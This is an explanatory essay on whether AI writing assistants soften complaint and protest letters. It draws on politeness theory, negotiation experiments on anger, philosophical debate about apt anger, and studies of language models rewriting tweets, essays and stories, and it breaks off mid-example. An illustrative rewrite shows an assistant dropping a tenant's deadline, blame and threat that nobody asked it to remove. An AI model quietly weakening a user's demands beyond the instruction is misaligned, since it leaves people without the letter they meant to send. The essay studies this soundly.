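# Whether AI writing assistants soften complaints and protest letters

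## What makes a complaint forceful, and where AI enters the writing

AI writing assistants are programs that produce, correct or rephrase text. Most run on large language models, which are trained on huge collections of text to continue or answer what a person types. People use them for job applications, essays, work email, and complaints to landlords, banks, councils and employers. Unlike most letters, a complaint is written to tell the reader that something has gone wrong, that the reader or their organisation is at fault, and that they must fix it. An assistant that makes the prose smoother and more polite may remove some of that message, or it may remove only the insults. Whether either change weakens the complaint depends on how one defines force.

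### Complaints, grievances and protests

Official definitions of a complaint are broad. *The Complaint Handling Code*, issued by the Housing Ombudsman and binding by statute on its member landlords in England since April 2024, defines a complaint as "an expression of dissatisfaction, however made" about the landlord's service, actions or failure to act. The resident need not use the word "complaint". The Ombudsman separates complaints from service requests, in which a resident asks the landlord to put something right. A landlord must acknowledge a complaint within five working days and normally answer it in full within another ten, whereas it must record, monitor and review a service request. An AI assistant that deleted every trace of dissatisfaction could therefore, in principle, turn a complaint into a service request. Only a thorough rewrite would do this, because landlords must offer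 the complaints route whenever a resident expresses dissatisfaction, however mildly.

Linguists treat complaining as a speech act, something a person does by speaking or writing, like promising or apologising. *The Speech Act of Complaint* (Kaharuddin and Hasyim, 2020) lists four preconditions proposed by the linguists Elite Olshtain and Liora Weinbach. The speaker expected something good to happen or something bad not to, sees what happened as harmful to them, holds the hearer responsible, and decides to say so. If the speaker doesn't hold the hearer responsible, the complaint is indirect, as when someone grumbles to a friend about a flatmate who never cleans.

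A grievance letter is an employee's written complaint to an employer. In Britain, according to IBB Law's *Grievances in the workplace*, it may concern the employer, a colleague or a third party, and may cover anything from terms of employment to bullying, discrimination or safety. A protest letter objects to a decision or policy, usually on behalf of more people than the signer, and a petition does the same with signatures attached. The handler is the person who reads the complaint and decides what to do about it, such as a property manager, customer service clerk, head teacher or legislator.

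### The parts that carry force

*Force of wording* is the strength of a text's accusations, demands, deadlines, stated consequences and expressions of anger. *Practical force* is what a complaint achieves, whether a remedy, a reply, signatures or a changed decision. A mild letter may still bring a refund, so evidence about wording does not show whether a complaint succeeds.

A complaint's force comes mostly from six parts: the facts alleged, the blame, the demand (the specific thing the complainant wants done), the deadline, the threatened consequence and the expressed emotion. A writer can strengthen or soften each one separately, and official advice on complaining depends on this. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, tells consumers to state exactly what they want and how long they will wait for a response, but not to write an angry, sarcastic or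 threatening letter. The FTC's sample letter is mild in tone and introduces the problem with "Unfortunately", but it still states the facts, encloses receipts, asks for a refund or repair, and sets a deadline after which the customer will contact a consumer protection agency.

A letter can also be angry and ask for nothing. *Filing a Complaint*, Community Tool Box's guide for community organisers, gives a teaching example in which the head of a local health coalition protests against cuts at a county clinic. She calls the plan ridiculous, mentions her family's debts and threatens the director of the health department with the loss of her job, but never says what she wants done. In the improved version, she writes to a state legislator without the anger or the threat. She reports a vote of the coalition's 150 members, explains that many residents would have to drive over 70 miles for care,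 urges him to restore the budget to its original level and asks for a response before the matter comes to a vote. The second letter would therefore count as softer if scored for anger but stronger if scored for its demand.

*Softening* means that the letter a writer sends is worded less forcefully than what they drafted or intended. One part of a letter's force can weaken while another strengthens, so a single overall score for tone may hide both changes.

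### Politeness, and a scale of severity

Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987) gives the standard account of why people soften what they say. Its central idea is *face*, a person's public self-image. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to act freely, without being imposed on. A complaint threatens both, because it criticises the reader and presses them to do something.

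The University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009) sets out a tree of options for someone with such a threat to deliver. The speaker can keep quiet, or go "off record" with a hint vague enough to deny later, such as a tenant's remark to the landlord that the flat is cold. The speaker can also go "on record" and make the intention plain, either baldly ("Fix the boiler") or with some redress for the damage to face. Redress towards positive face uses friendliness or praise ("You've always been a good landlord, so I'm sure you'll sort this out"). Redress towards negative face is called *negative politeness*, and it reduces the imposition on the reader through indirect requests, apologies and distance ("I'm sorry to trouble you, but would it be possible to have someone look at the boiler?"). It often includes *hedges*, which are words or phrases that weaken a claim or request, such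 as "perhaps" or "it appears that". Much of this wording is also common in business letters, so a writer who only wants to sound professional may use negative politeness without meaning to.

Politeness theory covers every kind of awkward message, but Olshtain and Weinbach devised a five-level scale specifically for complaints. The research examples in the table come from Seiji Fukazawa and Riko Umeki's review, *Second Language Complaint Realization and Its Future Directions*, and the boiler examples are invented.

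| Level | What the speaker does | Example from the research | Invented boiler example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Below the level of reproach | Hints, and avoids direct blame | "Don't worry about it, there's no real damage." | "Old boilers do break down." |
| 2. Annoyance or disapproval | Shows irritation without clearly naming the offender or the offence | "This is really unacceptable behavior." | "This is a miserable way to live." |
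| 3. Explicit complaint | Names the offender or the offence | "You're inconsiderate!" | "You have not repaired the boiler." |
| 4. Accusation and warning | Accuses, and hints at a sanction | "Next time, I'll let you wait for hours." | "You broke your word, and the council may hear about it." |
| 5. Immediate threat | Attacks openly | "You'd better pay the money right now." | "Get an engineer here now or I call the council." |

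Olshtain and Weinbach built the scale to compare 35 advanced learners of Hebrew with 35 native speakers. Participants wrote what they would say to someone who had arrived late for an appointment. Fukazawa and Umeki report that answers from both groups spread across the three middle levels, and that the learners leaned towards less face-threatening options.

The scale needs care when applied to letters, because it grades the main utterance of a short reply, whereas a letter may contain a level 2 sentence, a level 4 sentence and an apology. The order of the levels is also debatable. "You're inconsiderate!" ranks two levels below a demand for money, yet many people would be more upset by the personal remark. Demands also have no level of their own. A later researcher, Andrea DeCapua, added categories that separate a request for repair ("Could you get me in to see the doctor or make me another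 appointment?") from a demand for it ("I think you should give me a new appointment").

Computer scientists have used a related scheme to sort complaints automatically. *Modeling the Severity of Complaints in Social Media* (2021) labels posts with four categories from the linguist Anna Trosborg: no explicit reproach, disapproval, accusation and blame. These categories sort complaints by type, not intensity, so a mild grumble and a furious one can both count as disapproval. A program trained on these labels could miss a large drop in anger, and it would not detect whether a complaint set a deadline.

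### A tenant's letter, before and after

The following letter and its rewrite are invented. A tenant writes to a private landlord in England:

> My boiler has been broken for 23 days. You promised twice to send an engineer, and you broke both promises. I am fed up with living in a freezing flat. Repair the boiler by Friday. If you don't, I will go to the council.

Here is the kind of rewrite that an assistant might return to a tenant who asked for something more professional:

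> I am writing to express my concern about the boiler, which has been out of order for 23 days. It appears that the two engineer visits we discussed have not yet taken place. I would be grateful for your attention to this matter at your earliest convenience.

| Part | Tenant's letter | Rewrite | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts alleged | Broken for 23 days; two promises of an engineer | Out of order for 23 days; two visits "discussed" | Mostly: the promises have become discussions |
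| Blame | "You broke both promises" | "It appears that" the visits "have not yet taken place" | No |
| Demand | Repair the boiler | Give the matter "attention" | Only in weakened form |
| Deadline | Friday | "At your earliest convenience" | No |
| Threatened consequence | The council | None | No |
| Expressed emotion | "Fed up" | "Concern" | Only in weakened form |

The rewrite contains no false statements and would pass as a competent letter, but it doesn't tell the landlord that the tenant holds him responsible or that anything will happen if the boiler isn't repaired by Friday. A letter can be polite and still keep the demand, the deadline and the consequence, as in "Please repair the boiler by Friday. If it is still broken then, I will contact the council."

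The missing parts also had a legal basis. Shelter, a housing charity, explains in *Heating, hot water and power problems* that the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985 requires a landlord in England to keep the boiler in repair and working order. In *Complain to environmental health about private rented housing*, Shelter says the council can serve a landlord with a legal notice to fix serious problems, provided the tenant has told the landlord first. The tenant's last sentence therefore describes a realistic next step.

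The right amount of force depends on how long the dispute has run. Shelter's *How to report repairs to a private landlord or agent* has a gentle template in which the tenant lists the repairs, mentions worries about damage and health, and asks the landlord to get in touch to arrange a time. Shelter's *Repairs in your council or housing association home* has a follow-up template for tenants whose landlord has not responded, which gives the dates of earlier contact and asks the landlord to get in touch within two days. The invented rewrite makes a letter from day 23 read much like one from day one.

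### How assistants enter the writing

In *drafting*, a model writes the text from notes or a short request. If a tenant types only "write to my landlord about my broken boiler", the model has to supply the blame, the deadline and the consequence itself or leave them out, and it may well include them. On the website of Remedy AI, a company that sells AI help with tenants' disputes, a sample letter gives the landlord seven days to start repairs and warns that the tenant may otherwise arrange them, deduct the cost from the rent or go to court. A sample chosen to promote a product doesn't show what general chatbots usually produce, but it does show that drafting can add force that a hesitant tenant would not have dared to use. Since there is no earlier draft, a researcher can look for softening only by comparing the letter with what the person meant to say.

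*Rewriting* means having a model improve, correct or change the tone of a text that a person has finished. A reader can compare the two versions line by line, as with the tenant's letter. The changes depend heavily on the instruction. A request to fix the spelling doesn't call for changing the deadline, though the model may change it anyway, while a request for a professional tone leaves it to the model whether a threat to call the council is professional enough to keep.

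With tone buttons, the user selects a passage and picks a label such as "formal" or "friendly", and the software sends the model a ready-made instruction. The user typically does not see that instruction and cannot add "but keep Friday". *Autocomplete* suggests continuations while a person is typing, so it acts earlier and on smaller pieces of text. The tenant types "Please repair the boiler" and the software offers "at your earliest convenience". If the tenant accepts, that phrase replaces a deadline the tenant had not yet typed, and there is no angrier draft for comparison.

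Often the user wants a calmer letter. Office Watch's *AI Can Turn Your Angry Email Into One That Actually Gets Results* advises readers to write down everything they feel, paste it into any AI tool and ask for a polite but firm version. The article recommends this for uses including resignation emails, online reviews and disputes with landlords, and promises better results but offers no evidence. PolitePost's *Transparency* describes a website, running since December 2022, that only rewrites people's emails, and its creator reports that it became unexpectedly popular. The page's only figures are monthly running costs, which don't measure how many people use the site because they fell as cheaper models came out.

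Office Watch's example is a letter from a cartoon coyote to the company that sells him gadgets. Between the insults, he complains of a double charge and an order that has not arrived after two months. He says he desperately needs the goods, but he sets no deadline and never asks for the extra charge back. Office Watch suggests asking the AI for a polite version that still explains the problem and what the writer wants to happen. That prompt protects the facts and the demand, and might even sharpen the demand, but it leaves the blame, the deadline and any consequence to the model. A user who asks for less anger can't object to getting it, but may not have meant to give up a deadline. Any study of softening has to distinguish changes the user asked for from losses the user did not intend.

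### Three questions for the evidence

Is the wording softer? To answer this, researchers have to compare texts part by part, and to know what the user asked for.

An AI assistant can change what the writer asks for or believes. This is a change in *stance*, the position a text takes on a question and how firmly it takes it. A tenant who reads the suggested phrase "your attention to this matter" may come to feel that it is reasonable to settle for attention. An opponent of clinic cuts may accept a suggested sentence about difficult budgets and then find it persuasive. Such changes can happen even when the prose stays vigorous, so detecting them requires asking the writers as well as reading the letters.

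Only outcomes can show whether a softened complaint achieves less, and they depend on who handles it. Whether anger helps a complainant at all is a separate dispute. The landlord might ignore the angry letter and respond to the courteous one, or he might take "at your earliest convenience" as permission to wait.

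## Whether a softer complaint is a weaker one

A landlord may do less about a broken boiler if the tenant's letter is milder, and experiments can help show whether this happens. The tenant may also lose something that a working boiler would not replace, such as the chance to tell the landlord plainly that he behaved badly. Psychologists have mostly studied the practical loss, while philosophers have mostly studied the moral one. Whether either loss occurs depends on what the milder letter leaves out, because a writer can drop the anger and keep the blame, the demand and the deadline.

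### Anger as a sign of limits

*The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2004) reports the standard experiments on anger in bargaining, and *Emotion in social conflict* (van Kleef, 2004) describes them at length. In the first, 128 students in Amsterdam each played the seller of a batch of mobile phones. They negotiated the price, warranty and service contract by computer with a program posing as the buyer. Sellers could earn up to 760 points for good terms, but the points turned into lottery tickets only if the two sides reached a deal. After the first, third and fifth rounds, the seller saw a note about the buyer's next offer. Some notes included an angry remark ("this offer makes me really angry"), some a happy one, and some no emotion at all. The buyer's offers were the same in every case.

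Between the first round and the sixth, sellers with an angry buyer gave up 210 points, compared with 173 for sellers who saw no emotion and 122 for those with a happy buyer. Van Kleef had tested whether sellers would catch the buyer's anger and hold firm, or take it as a sign that the buyer would not settle for much less and concede to save the deal. The sellers reported feeling angrier, but they conceded anyway.

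A second experiment, with 103 students, varied how much the buyer conceded. When the buyer conceded little, sellers gave up 240 points to an angry buyer and 73 to a happy one. They guessed that the angry buyer had stricter limits, and this guess explained part of the difference. When the buyer conceded a lot, mood made no reliable difference, presumably because sellers could already see that a deal was close.

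On this account, anger works because it gives the reader information they lack. "I am fed up" on day 23 suggests to the landlord that the tenant will not wait much longer. "Repair the boiler by Friday, or I will go to the council" conveys this more exactly, so a letter that states when the tenant will act should need less anger.

The experiments are an imperfect guide to complaints for two reasons. The sellers believed the buyer did not know they could see the remarks, so they had little reason to suspect the buyer of putting on an act, whereas a complainant intends the recipient to read every word. The sellers also lost their lottery tickets if the talks failed, but a landlord who ignores a letter may lose nothing unless something happens afterwards.

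### How anger backfires

The angry buyers got better terms but made a worse impression, which sellers in the first experiment rated 1.68 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for buyers who showed no emotion. A bad impression may not matter to someone who wants a refund from a company they will never use again, but it matters more to a tenant who will need the same landlord next winter or an employee who hopes to stay in the job.

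Anger can also make people want to retaliate, according to earlier research reviewed by Yip and Schweinsberg (2017), and negotiators with less power than their angry counterpart are more likely to do so covertly. A customer service clerk who isn't allowed to answer rudely could still take as long as the rules permit to reply, or read the refund policy as narrowly as possible.

The amount of anger matters too. Rice Business reports that in research by Hajo Adam and Jeanne Brett, moderate anger made a negotiator look tough and won larger concessions than no anger, while intense anger seemed inappropriate and won less than moderate anger. Toning a furious letter down to a firm one might therefore help the writer, but removing all displeasure might undo the gain.

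The target of the anger also matters. Steinel (2007) starts from the old advice to negotiators to separate the people from the problem, and argues that the effect of an emotion depends on how people communicate it. In that line of research, anger about an offer drew more concessions than anger at the person who made it. "This delay is outrageous" should then work better than "you are a disgrace". Harinck and Van Kleef (2012) found that anger helped in conflicts about interests, such as money, but provoked retaliation in conflicts about values. Many protest letters are about values, so results from haggling over phones may not apply to them.

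### What angry customers get

*When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease* (Glikson, Rees and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiments closest to real complaints. Participants played a bank employee, read a written complaint from a customer whom the bank had charged a commission of 1.3% per quarter, and decided how much compensation to pay him. In both versions of the complaint, the customer says that he is really angry, that the commission is too high and that the bank's representative promised him something else. The angrier version adds several exclamation marks and the words "How dare you!"

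The researchers expected the answer to depend on *power distance*, or how far a person accepts unequal power as legitimate. They first compared 157 business students in Israel, where power distance is low, and Singapore, where it is high. They then measured each person's power distance among 131 MBA students in the United States. The last experiment used a different complaint, about a $30 overdraft fee, and 65 people who had done service work. These participants also read that customers could not harm the firm's employees.

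| Who set the compensation | Milder complaint | Angrier complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Israel | $132 | $259 |
| Students in Singapore | $218 | $76 |
| US students with low power distance | $67 | $129 |
| US students with high power distance | $166 | $87 |
| Service workers told that customers could not harm them | $27.72 | $20.62 |

Students with low power distance paid roughly twice as much in response to the angrier complaint as to the less angry one. Those with high power distance paid about half as much for the angrier complaint in the United States and about a third as much in Singapore. Among the US students, those with low power distance paid the angrier customer more because they found him threatening. Those with high power distance paid him less because they found him inappropriate, which the researchers measured by asking whether he was polite, rude or respectful. A complainant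 rarely knows whether the reader has high or low power distance.

The service workers all had low power distance, so the earlier results predicted that they would pay an angrier customer more. But the experiment played down the threat, and they paid the angrier customer less. Glikson and colleagues conclude that anger raises compensation only when it frightens the reader. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment also changed the complaint and the participants, and had no comparison group that still felt threatened. If the conclusion is right, anger should work poorly against a large organisation whose staff feel protected by its procedures.

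None of these experiments tested a calm letter. In the first comparison, readers rated the customer's anger at 3.9 out of 5 even in the milder complaint, and at 4.4 in the angrier one. The demand also changed, from "Please lower it and compensate me" to "Lower it and compensate me immediately!" Because the angrier customer was also blunter and more urgent, it is impossible to separate the effect of his anger from the effect of how he worded the demand. All the payments were hypothetical.

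In the questions about threat, participants rated whether the customer seemed threatening, but also whether he was likely to harm the company's reputation and to tell other people about the complaint. A customer can state those consequences calmly.

### A calm letter can be severe

Sinaceur, van Kleef and colleagues (2011) argue in *Hot or cold* that anger works because it implies a threat. In three computer-mediated negotiations, they sent participants either angry messages or open threats from a simulated counterpart. The threats won larger concessions because participants saw people who made threats as confident and in control of their own feelings and decisions. This advantage held even when participants had an attractive alternative to reaching a deal.

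This is the best evidence that a writer can lower the temperature of a complaint without weakening it in practice. It also shows which cuts are dangerous. The tenant's letter about the boiler could lose its angriest sentence and still read:

> My boiler has been broken for 23 days, and the flat is freezing. You promised twice to send an engineer, and you broke both promises. Repair the boiler by Friday. If you don't, I will go to the council.

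This edit removes only "I am fed up". The letter still contains the accusation and the warning, and it may frighten a landlord more than the original did. The edit needed some care, because the same sentence also mentioned that the flat was freezing. The earlier rewrite, which described visits as "discussed" and used the phrase "earliest convenience", removed the threat, the deadline and most of the blame. The experiments suggest that those parts make a complaint effective.

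A severe message can be quiet in speech too. *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) describes a 1965 Cambridge Union debate between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley. Baldwin began quietly, saying that he had picked the cotton and built the railroads under someone else's whip, for nothing, and that nobody could challenge this because it was a matter of historical record. Although Baldwin spoke calmly, Buckley's answer treated his anger as the problem. Buckley did not dispute the facts, but he told Black Americans to stop dwelling on them and be practical, and warned that a confrontation would meet with force.

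### The case against anger

If anger is a mistake in itself, removing it from a complaint is an improvement whatever the landlord does. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Transitional Anger* (2015) that anger is irrational, resting in some cases on magical thinking and in others on bad values. She develops both charges in her book *Anger and Forgiveness*. Thomason's review of the book, also titled *Anger and Forgiveness*, explains that the magical thinking is the idea that making the offender suffer will ease the victim's pain or repair the damage. In the other cases, people treat an injury as a loss of rank and try to regain rank by pushing the offender lower, which Nussbaum sees as caring too much about status.

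Nussbaum's argument applies even if every fact in the tenant's letter is true, because it concerns the purpose of the anger. Wishing the landlord a winter without heating will not warm the flat, and neither will humiliating him in front of the neighbours. The threat to call the council is different because it is meant to get the boiler repaired.

Nussbaum accepts one borderline kind of anger, which she calls *transition-anger*. Another review of the book, Prospect's *Anger and Forgiveness*, quotes the thought behind it as "How outrageous. Something should be done about that." The person is outraged but, according to The University of Chicago Magazine, doesn't want the offender to suffer. The thought contains both a judgement that somebody did wrong and a demand for action. On Nussbaum's view, then, a letter loses nothing of value when its insults are removed, and very little when "I am fed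 up" is. But a letter that describes broken promises as visits that were "discussed" loses both the outrage and the call for action. Even if the landlord repairs the boiler, he still hasn't had to answer for the promises.

Nussbaum also claims that non-anger works. Victoria University of Wellington's *Anger, and the politics of blame* (2018) reports a lecture in which she cited the movements led by Gandhi, Martin Luther King and Nelson Mandela. Srinivasan thinks it naive to suppose that white America would have embraced King's vision without the threat of Malcolm X's angry defiance. The examples cannot settle the question, because each movement also contained angry people and nobody can know how it would have fared without them.

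Taylor (2019), in *Resentment, Sympathy, and Indignation*, objects on other grounds, arguing that justified resentment deters injury and preserves human dignity. In the boiler case, the tenant's resentment is a response to past treatment, but it also gives the landlord a reason not to break a third promise and shows that the tenant expects better. A letter without resentment could get this boiler repaired but leave the landlord just as careless about the next repair.

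### Anger that fits the facts

Srinivasan is willing to grant that anger usually makes things worse, but she argues that this doesn't settle what an angry person should do. Anger can be *apt*, meaning that it fits the way things are, and an apt response has a value of its own even when it does harm.

She counts anger as apt only if it responds to a real moral violation and the angry person knows about the violation, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. A boiler that fails on a cold night is bad luck, so fury at the landlord that same evening would be inapt even if every word of the complaint were true. By contrast, "fed up" looks like a proportionate response to two broken promises and 23 days without heat, though a lifelong vendetta would be out of proportion.

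Srinivasan argues that apt anger matters even when it gets nothing done, and compares it to appreciating beauty. Someone who knew that a painting was beautiful but felt nothing when looking at it would be missing something, and so would someone who knew about an injustice but felt no anger. People also use anger to mark a wrong in public and call on others to see it as a wrong. A sceptic could reply that only actions matter, and that feelings are useful when they lead to good ones. Srinivasan answers that the same reasoning would strip beauty and knowledge of their value too. This will not persuade a sceptic who accepts that consequence, but most people don't accept it.

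On this view, a softened letter that never says the landlord did wrong fails to call on him to recognize it, even if it gets the repair done. The severe but calm version does much better because it keeps "you broke both promises". It still reports the wrong without showing that it hurt anyone, which Srinivasan would count as a real, if small, loss. Her view also answers Nussbaum's objection about payback. An angry person may want recognition more than revenge, as when someone wants a friend who betrayed them to understand the pain it caused. A tenant may want the landlord to admit that he broke his word, and he could make the repair without admitting it.

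The argument is strongest when the writer's identity makes anger risky. A Black employee might write a grievance letter that accurately lists her manager's racist remarks, with dates and witnesses. If she shows her anger, the person handling the complaint may decide that she is aggressive and stop paying attention to the facts. Srinivasan describes how this kind of dismissal turns "why is she angry?" from a question about what happened to her into a question about what is wrong with her. People often call a milder form of this *tone policing*, which means responding to a complaint's tone instead of its content.

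The employee must then choose between expressing anger that fits the facts and getting the outcome she needs. Srinivasan calls having to make this choice *affective injustice*, a second wrong in addition to the original one. A calm letter might win her an investigation and a transfer, but she would still have had to hold back her anger to get them, when a colleague whose reputation made anger less risky would not. Friends who advise her to stay calm may be right that it improves her chances. Srinivasan objects that such advice makes the victim responsible for managing the problem and treats the handler's prejudice as something that can't be changed.

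Paytas (2022), in *Aptness Isn't Enough*, rejects this defence. He accepts that fitting anger involves an accurate appraisal of wrongdoing, but argues that we should still give up the anger. The dispute is easier to settle for letters than for feelings, because a writer can leave her anger out of a complaint and keep the accurate appraisal, as long as the edit leaves the accusation unchanged.

Srinivasan doubts that most people can avoid the conflict by feeling furious and writing politely, because for them raising one's voice is part of being angry. In an interview, *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2025), she says that non-violent movements do teach people to stay outwardly calm, but that this takes training and is much harder to do alone. Her point is stronger for speech than for writing, since a tenant can shout at home, wait an hour and then type a polite letter. But the letter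 then doesn't communicate the tenant's anger to the person who reads it.

### The work of staying calm

In *Anger, Affective Injustice and Emotion Regulation*, Archer and Mills examine the methods psychologists have catalogued for regulating anger and find that each has drawbacks for people who are told to let go of theirs. Avoiding situations that provoke anger takes victims out of the places where they could object. Looking away leaves them knowing less about what is being done to them. Both methods would tend to stop people from writing a complaint at all.

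*Reappraisal*, which means thinking about the situation differently, has a better record. Archer and Mills cite research linking it to higher well-being and finding that it reduces anger. But the victim may revise the judgement along with the feeling. A tenant who decides that the landlord is probably busy may calm down because she no longer believes the landlord did anything wrong. Taking an outsider's view has a subtler drawback. Archer and Mills argue that "you wronged me" is a more forceful claim than "you have done wrong", because the speaker makes it as the victim. Much formal complaint prose says only that something "has not yet taken place", which mentions neither the victim nor the wrongdoer.

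The last method is *suppression*, which means feeling the anger but hiding it. In one experiment, participants looked at slides of injured men and read about them. Those who had to hide their emotions later remembered less than those who had to reappraise. Other studies link suppression to lower well-being and a higher risk of heart disease. This research mostly concerns people controlling their faces and voices, and some of it shows only a correlation between suppression and illness, so it is weak evidence that editing a letter does any harm.

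Archer and Mills make an exception that fits letters well. They suggest that counting to ten before replying is closer to regulating communication than to regulating emotion, and that it doesn't harm the person's knowledge. A tenant who writes an angry draft and sends a calm, accurate letter has arguably done the same thing. The calm version becomes a concern when it changes what the tenant believes happened. It may also fail to win a better response. The employee with the grievance could remove all the anger from her letter and still get the hostile reading she was trying to avoid. Archer and Mills cite work by Robin DiAngelo on white people's defensiveness about race, which suggests that even a calm discussion can set it off.

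### Anger that other people share

Some writers defend anger for its effect on the people who are wronged, whether or not it moves the person who wronged them. The poet and essayist Audre Lorde, whom Srinivasan quotes, called anger a source of energy for progress and an act of clarification, because it helps women to see their own oppression. In *The Case for Rage* (2021), Myisha Cherry builds on Lorde to defend a specific kind of anger at racism, which she calls Lordean rage. It aims at change and includes concern for everyone who suffers the injustice. Because it does not seek revenge, it answers part of Nussbaum's case.

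In Cherry's argument, the important readers of the employee's grievance might be her colleagues. If a softened letter gets her a transfer, her own problem is solved, but the others who work for that manager lose a letter from which they could have learned that they were not alone and had reason to act. The argument applies less well to the tenant, because a private letter about one boiler has no such audience unless the landlord owns the whole building and the neighbours are cold too.

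Srinivasan now puts more weight on this collective side. In the interview with Law, she says that apt anger most often backfires where no organised movement exists to direct it, and that good movements teach people to express it with discipline. By that reasoning, a calm, severe letter helps a lone complainant most, while a group with signatures behind it can sound angrier with less risk. A petition also has to attract signatures before any handler reads it, and anger that would put off a landlord might persuade strangers to sign.

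## What rewriting does to emotion and stance

Whether anger helps a complaint matters here only if AI assistants remove it. Several teams have tested this by having models rewrite or continue texts that people wrote without AI, then comparing the results with the originals. They used tweets, product reviews, student essays and personal stories, but no complaint letters. Their findings appear to conflict. Some found that models flatten emotion, while others found that models add both pleasant and unpleasant emotional words. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how the teams measured emotion.

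### Tweets and posts about climate change

The largest rewriting experiment used 50,000 tweets. Warwick Business School's *How generative AI distorts human sentiment* describes an early version, in which researchers had GPT-4 rephrase the tweets. They scored the originals and the rewrites with VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative a text sounds. Most tweets moved closer to neutral. *PNAS Nexus* published the finished paper, *Echoes of authenticity*, in February 2025. According to ScienceBlog, the tweets were about climate change, those with strong emotions lost much of their intensity, and Amazon product reviews showed a similar effect.

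IT Brief UK quotes Ashkan Eshghi, one of the researchers, as saying that negative tweets moved towards neutral more than positive ones did. If that held for letters, a complaint would lose more of its emotion than a thank-you note.

Some of this shift could come from the scoring. *Digital Epidemiology of Prescription Drug References on X (Formerly Twitter)* explains that VADER adds up the scores of the words on its list, then adjusts the total for punctuation and capital letters. An assistant that changed "THIS IS A DISGRACE!!!" to "This is a disgrace." would move the score closer to neutral without changing a word. That counts as softening, since capitals and exclamation marks express anger, but it would not affect a demand or deadline in the next sentence. Very high and very low scores also tend to be partly due to chance, so almost any rewording would bring some of them closer to the middle.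 Comparing the assistant's rewrites with human paraphrases would show how much of the change is due to the model.

*Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also studied climate change, using 12,200 posts from Twitter and 10,900 from Reddit. Gemma 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku either continued the posts, under instructions to act as the author, or replied to them, but did not rewrite them. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts, then scored every text for six emotions and for neutrality.

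When Gemma continued angry Reddit posts, 34% of its continuations were still angry, and many of the rest were neutral. Its replies were even calmer, and more than half of its replies to emotional posts were neutral. Only the continuations are relevant to writing assistants, because they resemble autocomplete, whereas a reply doesn't soften the person's own writing.

Xu and colleagues' study does not establish whether the models reduced anger overall. They write both that most outputs were less angry than the human posts and that anger increased. Their statistical comparison lists anger as lower in all eight combinations of model and task on Reddit, and in four of the eight on Twitter. The seven rows of results for Twitter are identical to the seven for Reddit, including the significance marks, but appear under different emotions. The row that shows a fall in every case is labelled "anger"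 for Reddit and "disgust" for Twitter. Two separate sets of posts are very unlikely to produce this by chance, so at least some of the rows are probably wrong. The figures for individual posts still suggest a drift towards neutral.

### Essays and stories that gained emotional words

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found what looks like the opposite. They used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, arguing for or against self-driving cars. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, to compare the models' revisions with the students' own.

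The researchers tried five instructions: revise the essay, rewrite it at a similar length, revise it for grammar, finish it from its first paragraph, or expand on its ideas. They measured emotion with the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links English words to eight emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. In general revisions, the models increased the density of positive words by 37–54% and of negative words by 24–38%. The students' own revisions typically changed each category by less than 5%. The paper's introduction describes the increase as roughly a doubling, which overstates these figures.

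*Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026) found a smaller increase in emotional words with newer models and more personal texts. It used 300 first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from sources such as oral histories, written recollections and Reddit. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts. The first asked the model to improve the story while keeping its meaning, the second to improve it while keeping the author's voice and emotional tone, and the third simply to rewrite it. Under the first prompt, the density of emotional words from the NRC list rose by 14.4%, while contractions fell by 31.4%.

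A rewritten text can keep its emotional words and still sound calmer. In one story from the collection, the writer describes a break-up in one long rush of clauses and says, "I can't stop crying." GPT-5.4 divided the rush into orderly sentences and changed "can't" to "cannot." It kept the phrase "absolutely broken," so a count of emotional words would show no loss of emotion.

Neither team asked for less emotion, so these changes differ from the ones a tenant would get by requesting a calmer letter. The results suggest that a tenant who asked only for better writing might get back a more formal letter with more words like "disappointed" and "concerned".

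### Why averages mislead

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, tested several models on the same self-driving-car essays, including the students' later drafts, as well as on other student essays and a set of very short arguments in English and German. Their detailed sentiment results come from Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, which received three example revisions before improving each text. They counted a text as more positive or more negative if its sentiment score moved by more than 20% of its original value.

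Huber and Niklaus report 335 negative shifts (46.16%), 203 neutral (26.40%) and 211 positive (27.44%), but the counts and percentages don't match. The counts add up to 749, which would make the percentages 44.7, 27.1 and 28.2. The printed percentages fit a total of 769 with 355 negative shifts, so "335" is probably a misprint. With either count, negative shifts were the most common but made up less than half of the total.

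The average shift was +628.55%, but the median was −14.59%. The average is so high because the researchers divided each change by the text's original score, and some texts started very close to zero. A text that went from 0.001 to 0.101 would count as a 10,000% increase, though few readers would notice the difference. The average score barely changed, from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1.

Huber and Niklaus describe the rewritten texts as both more negative and more neutral. Both descriptions can be true because the originals scored slightly positive, so moving towards zero meant moving down. A furious letter starts far below zero and would have to become more positive to become more neutral. The direction of the change in these essays therefore does not predict how rewriting would change a complaint.

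An average can also hide softening completely. If five complaints go from −0.6 to −0.3 and five letters of praise go from +0.6 to +0.3, every text has lost half its emotion, but the average is zero before and after.

The rewrites softened the essays' sentiment without weakening their arguments. Models that rated the texts usually scored the new versions as more coherent and persuasive. Two human reviewers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the rewrite 79% of the time, though they agreed with each other on only about two-thirds of the texts. The rewriting models mostly shortened the longer texts by merging sentences, and lengthened the very short ones by about 40%. Shortening might help a long, rambling complaint, as long as the rewrite keeps any deadline the complaint sets.

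### How one letter can get conflicting scores

The following invented example shows how the measures can disagree. A tenant writes:

> You broke both promises. I am fed up. Repair the boiler by Friday!

An assistant turns this into:

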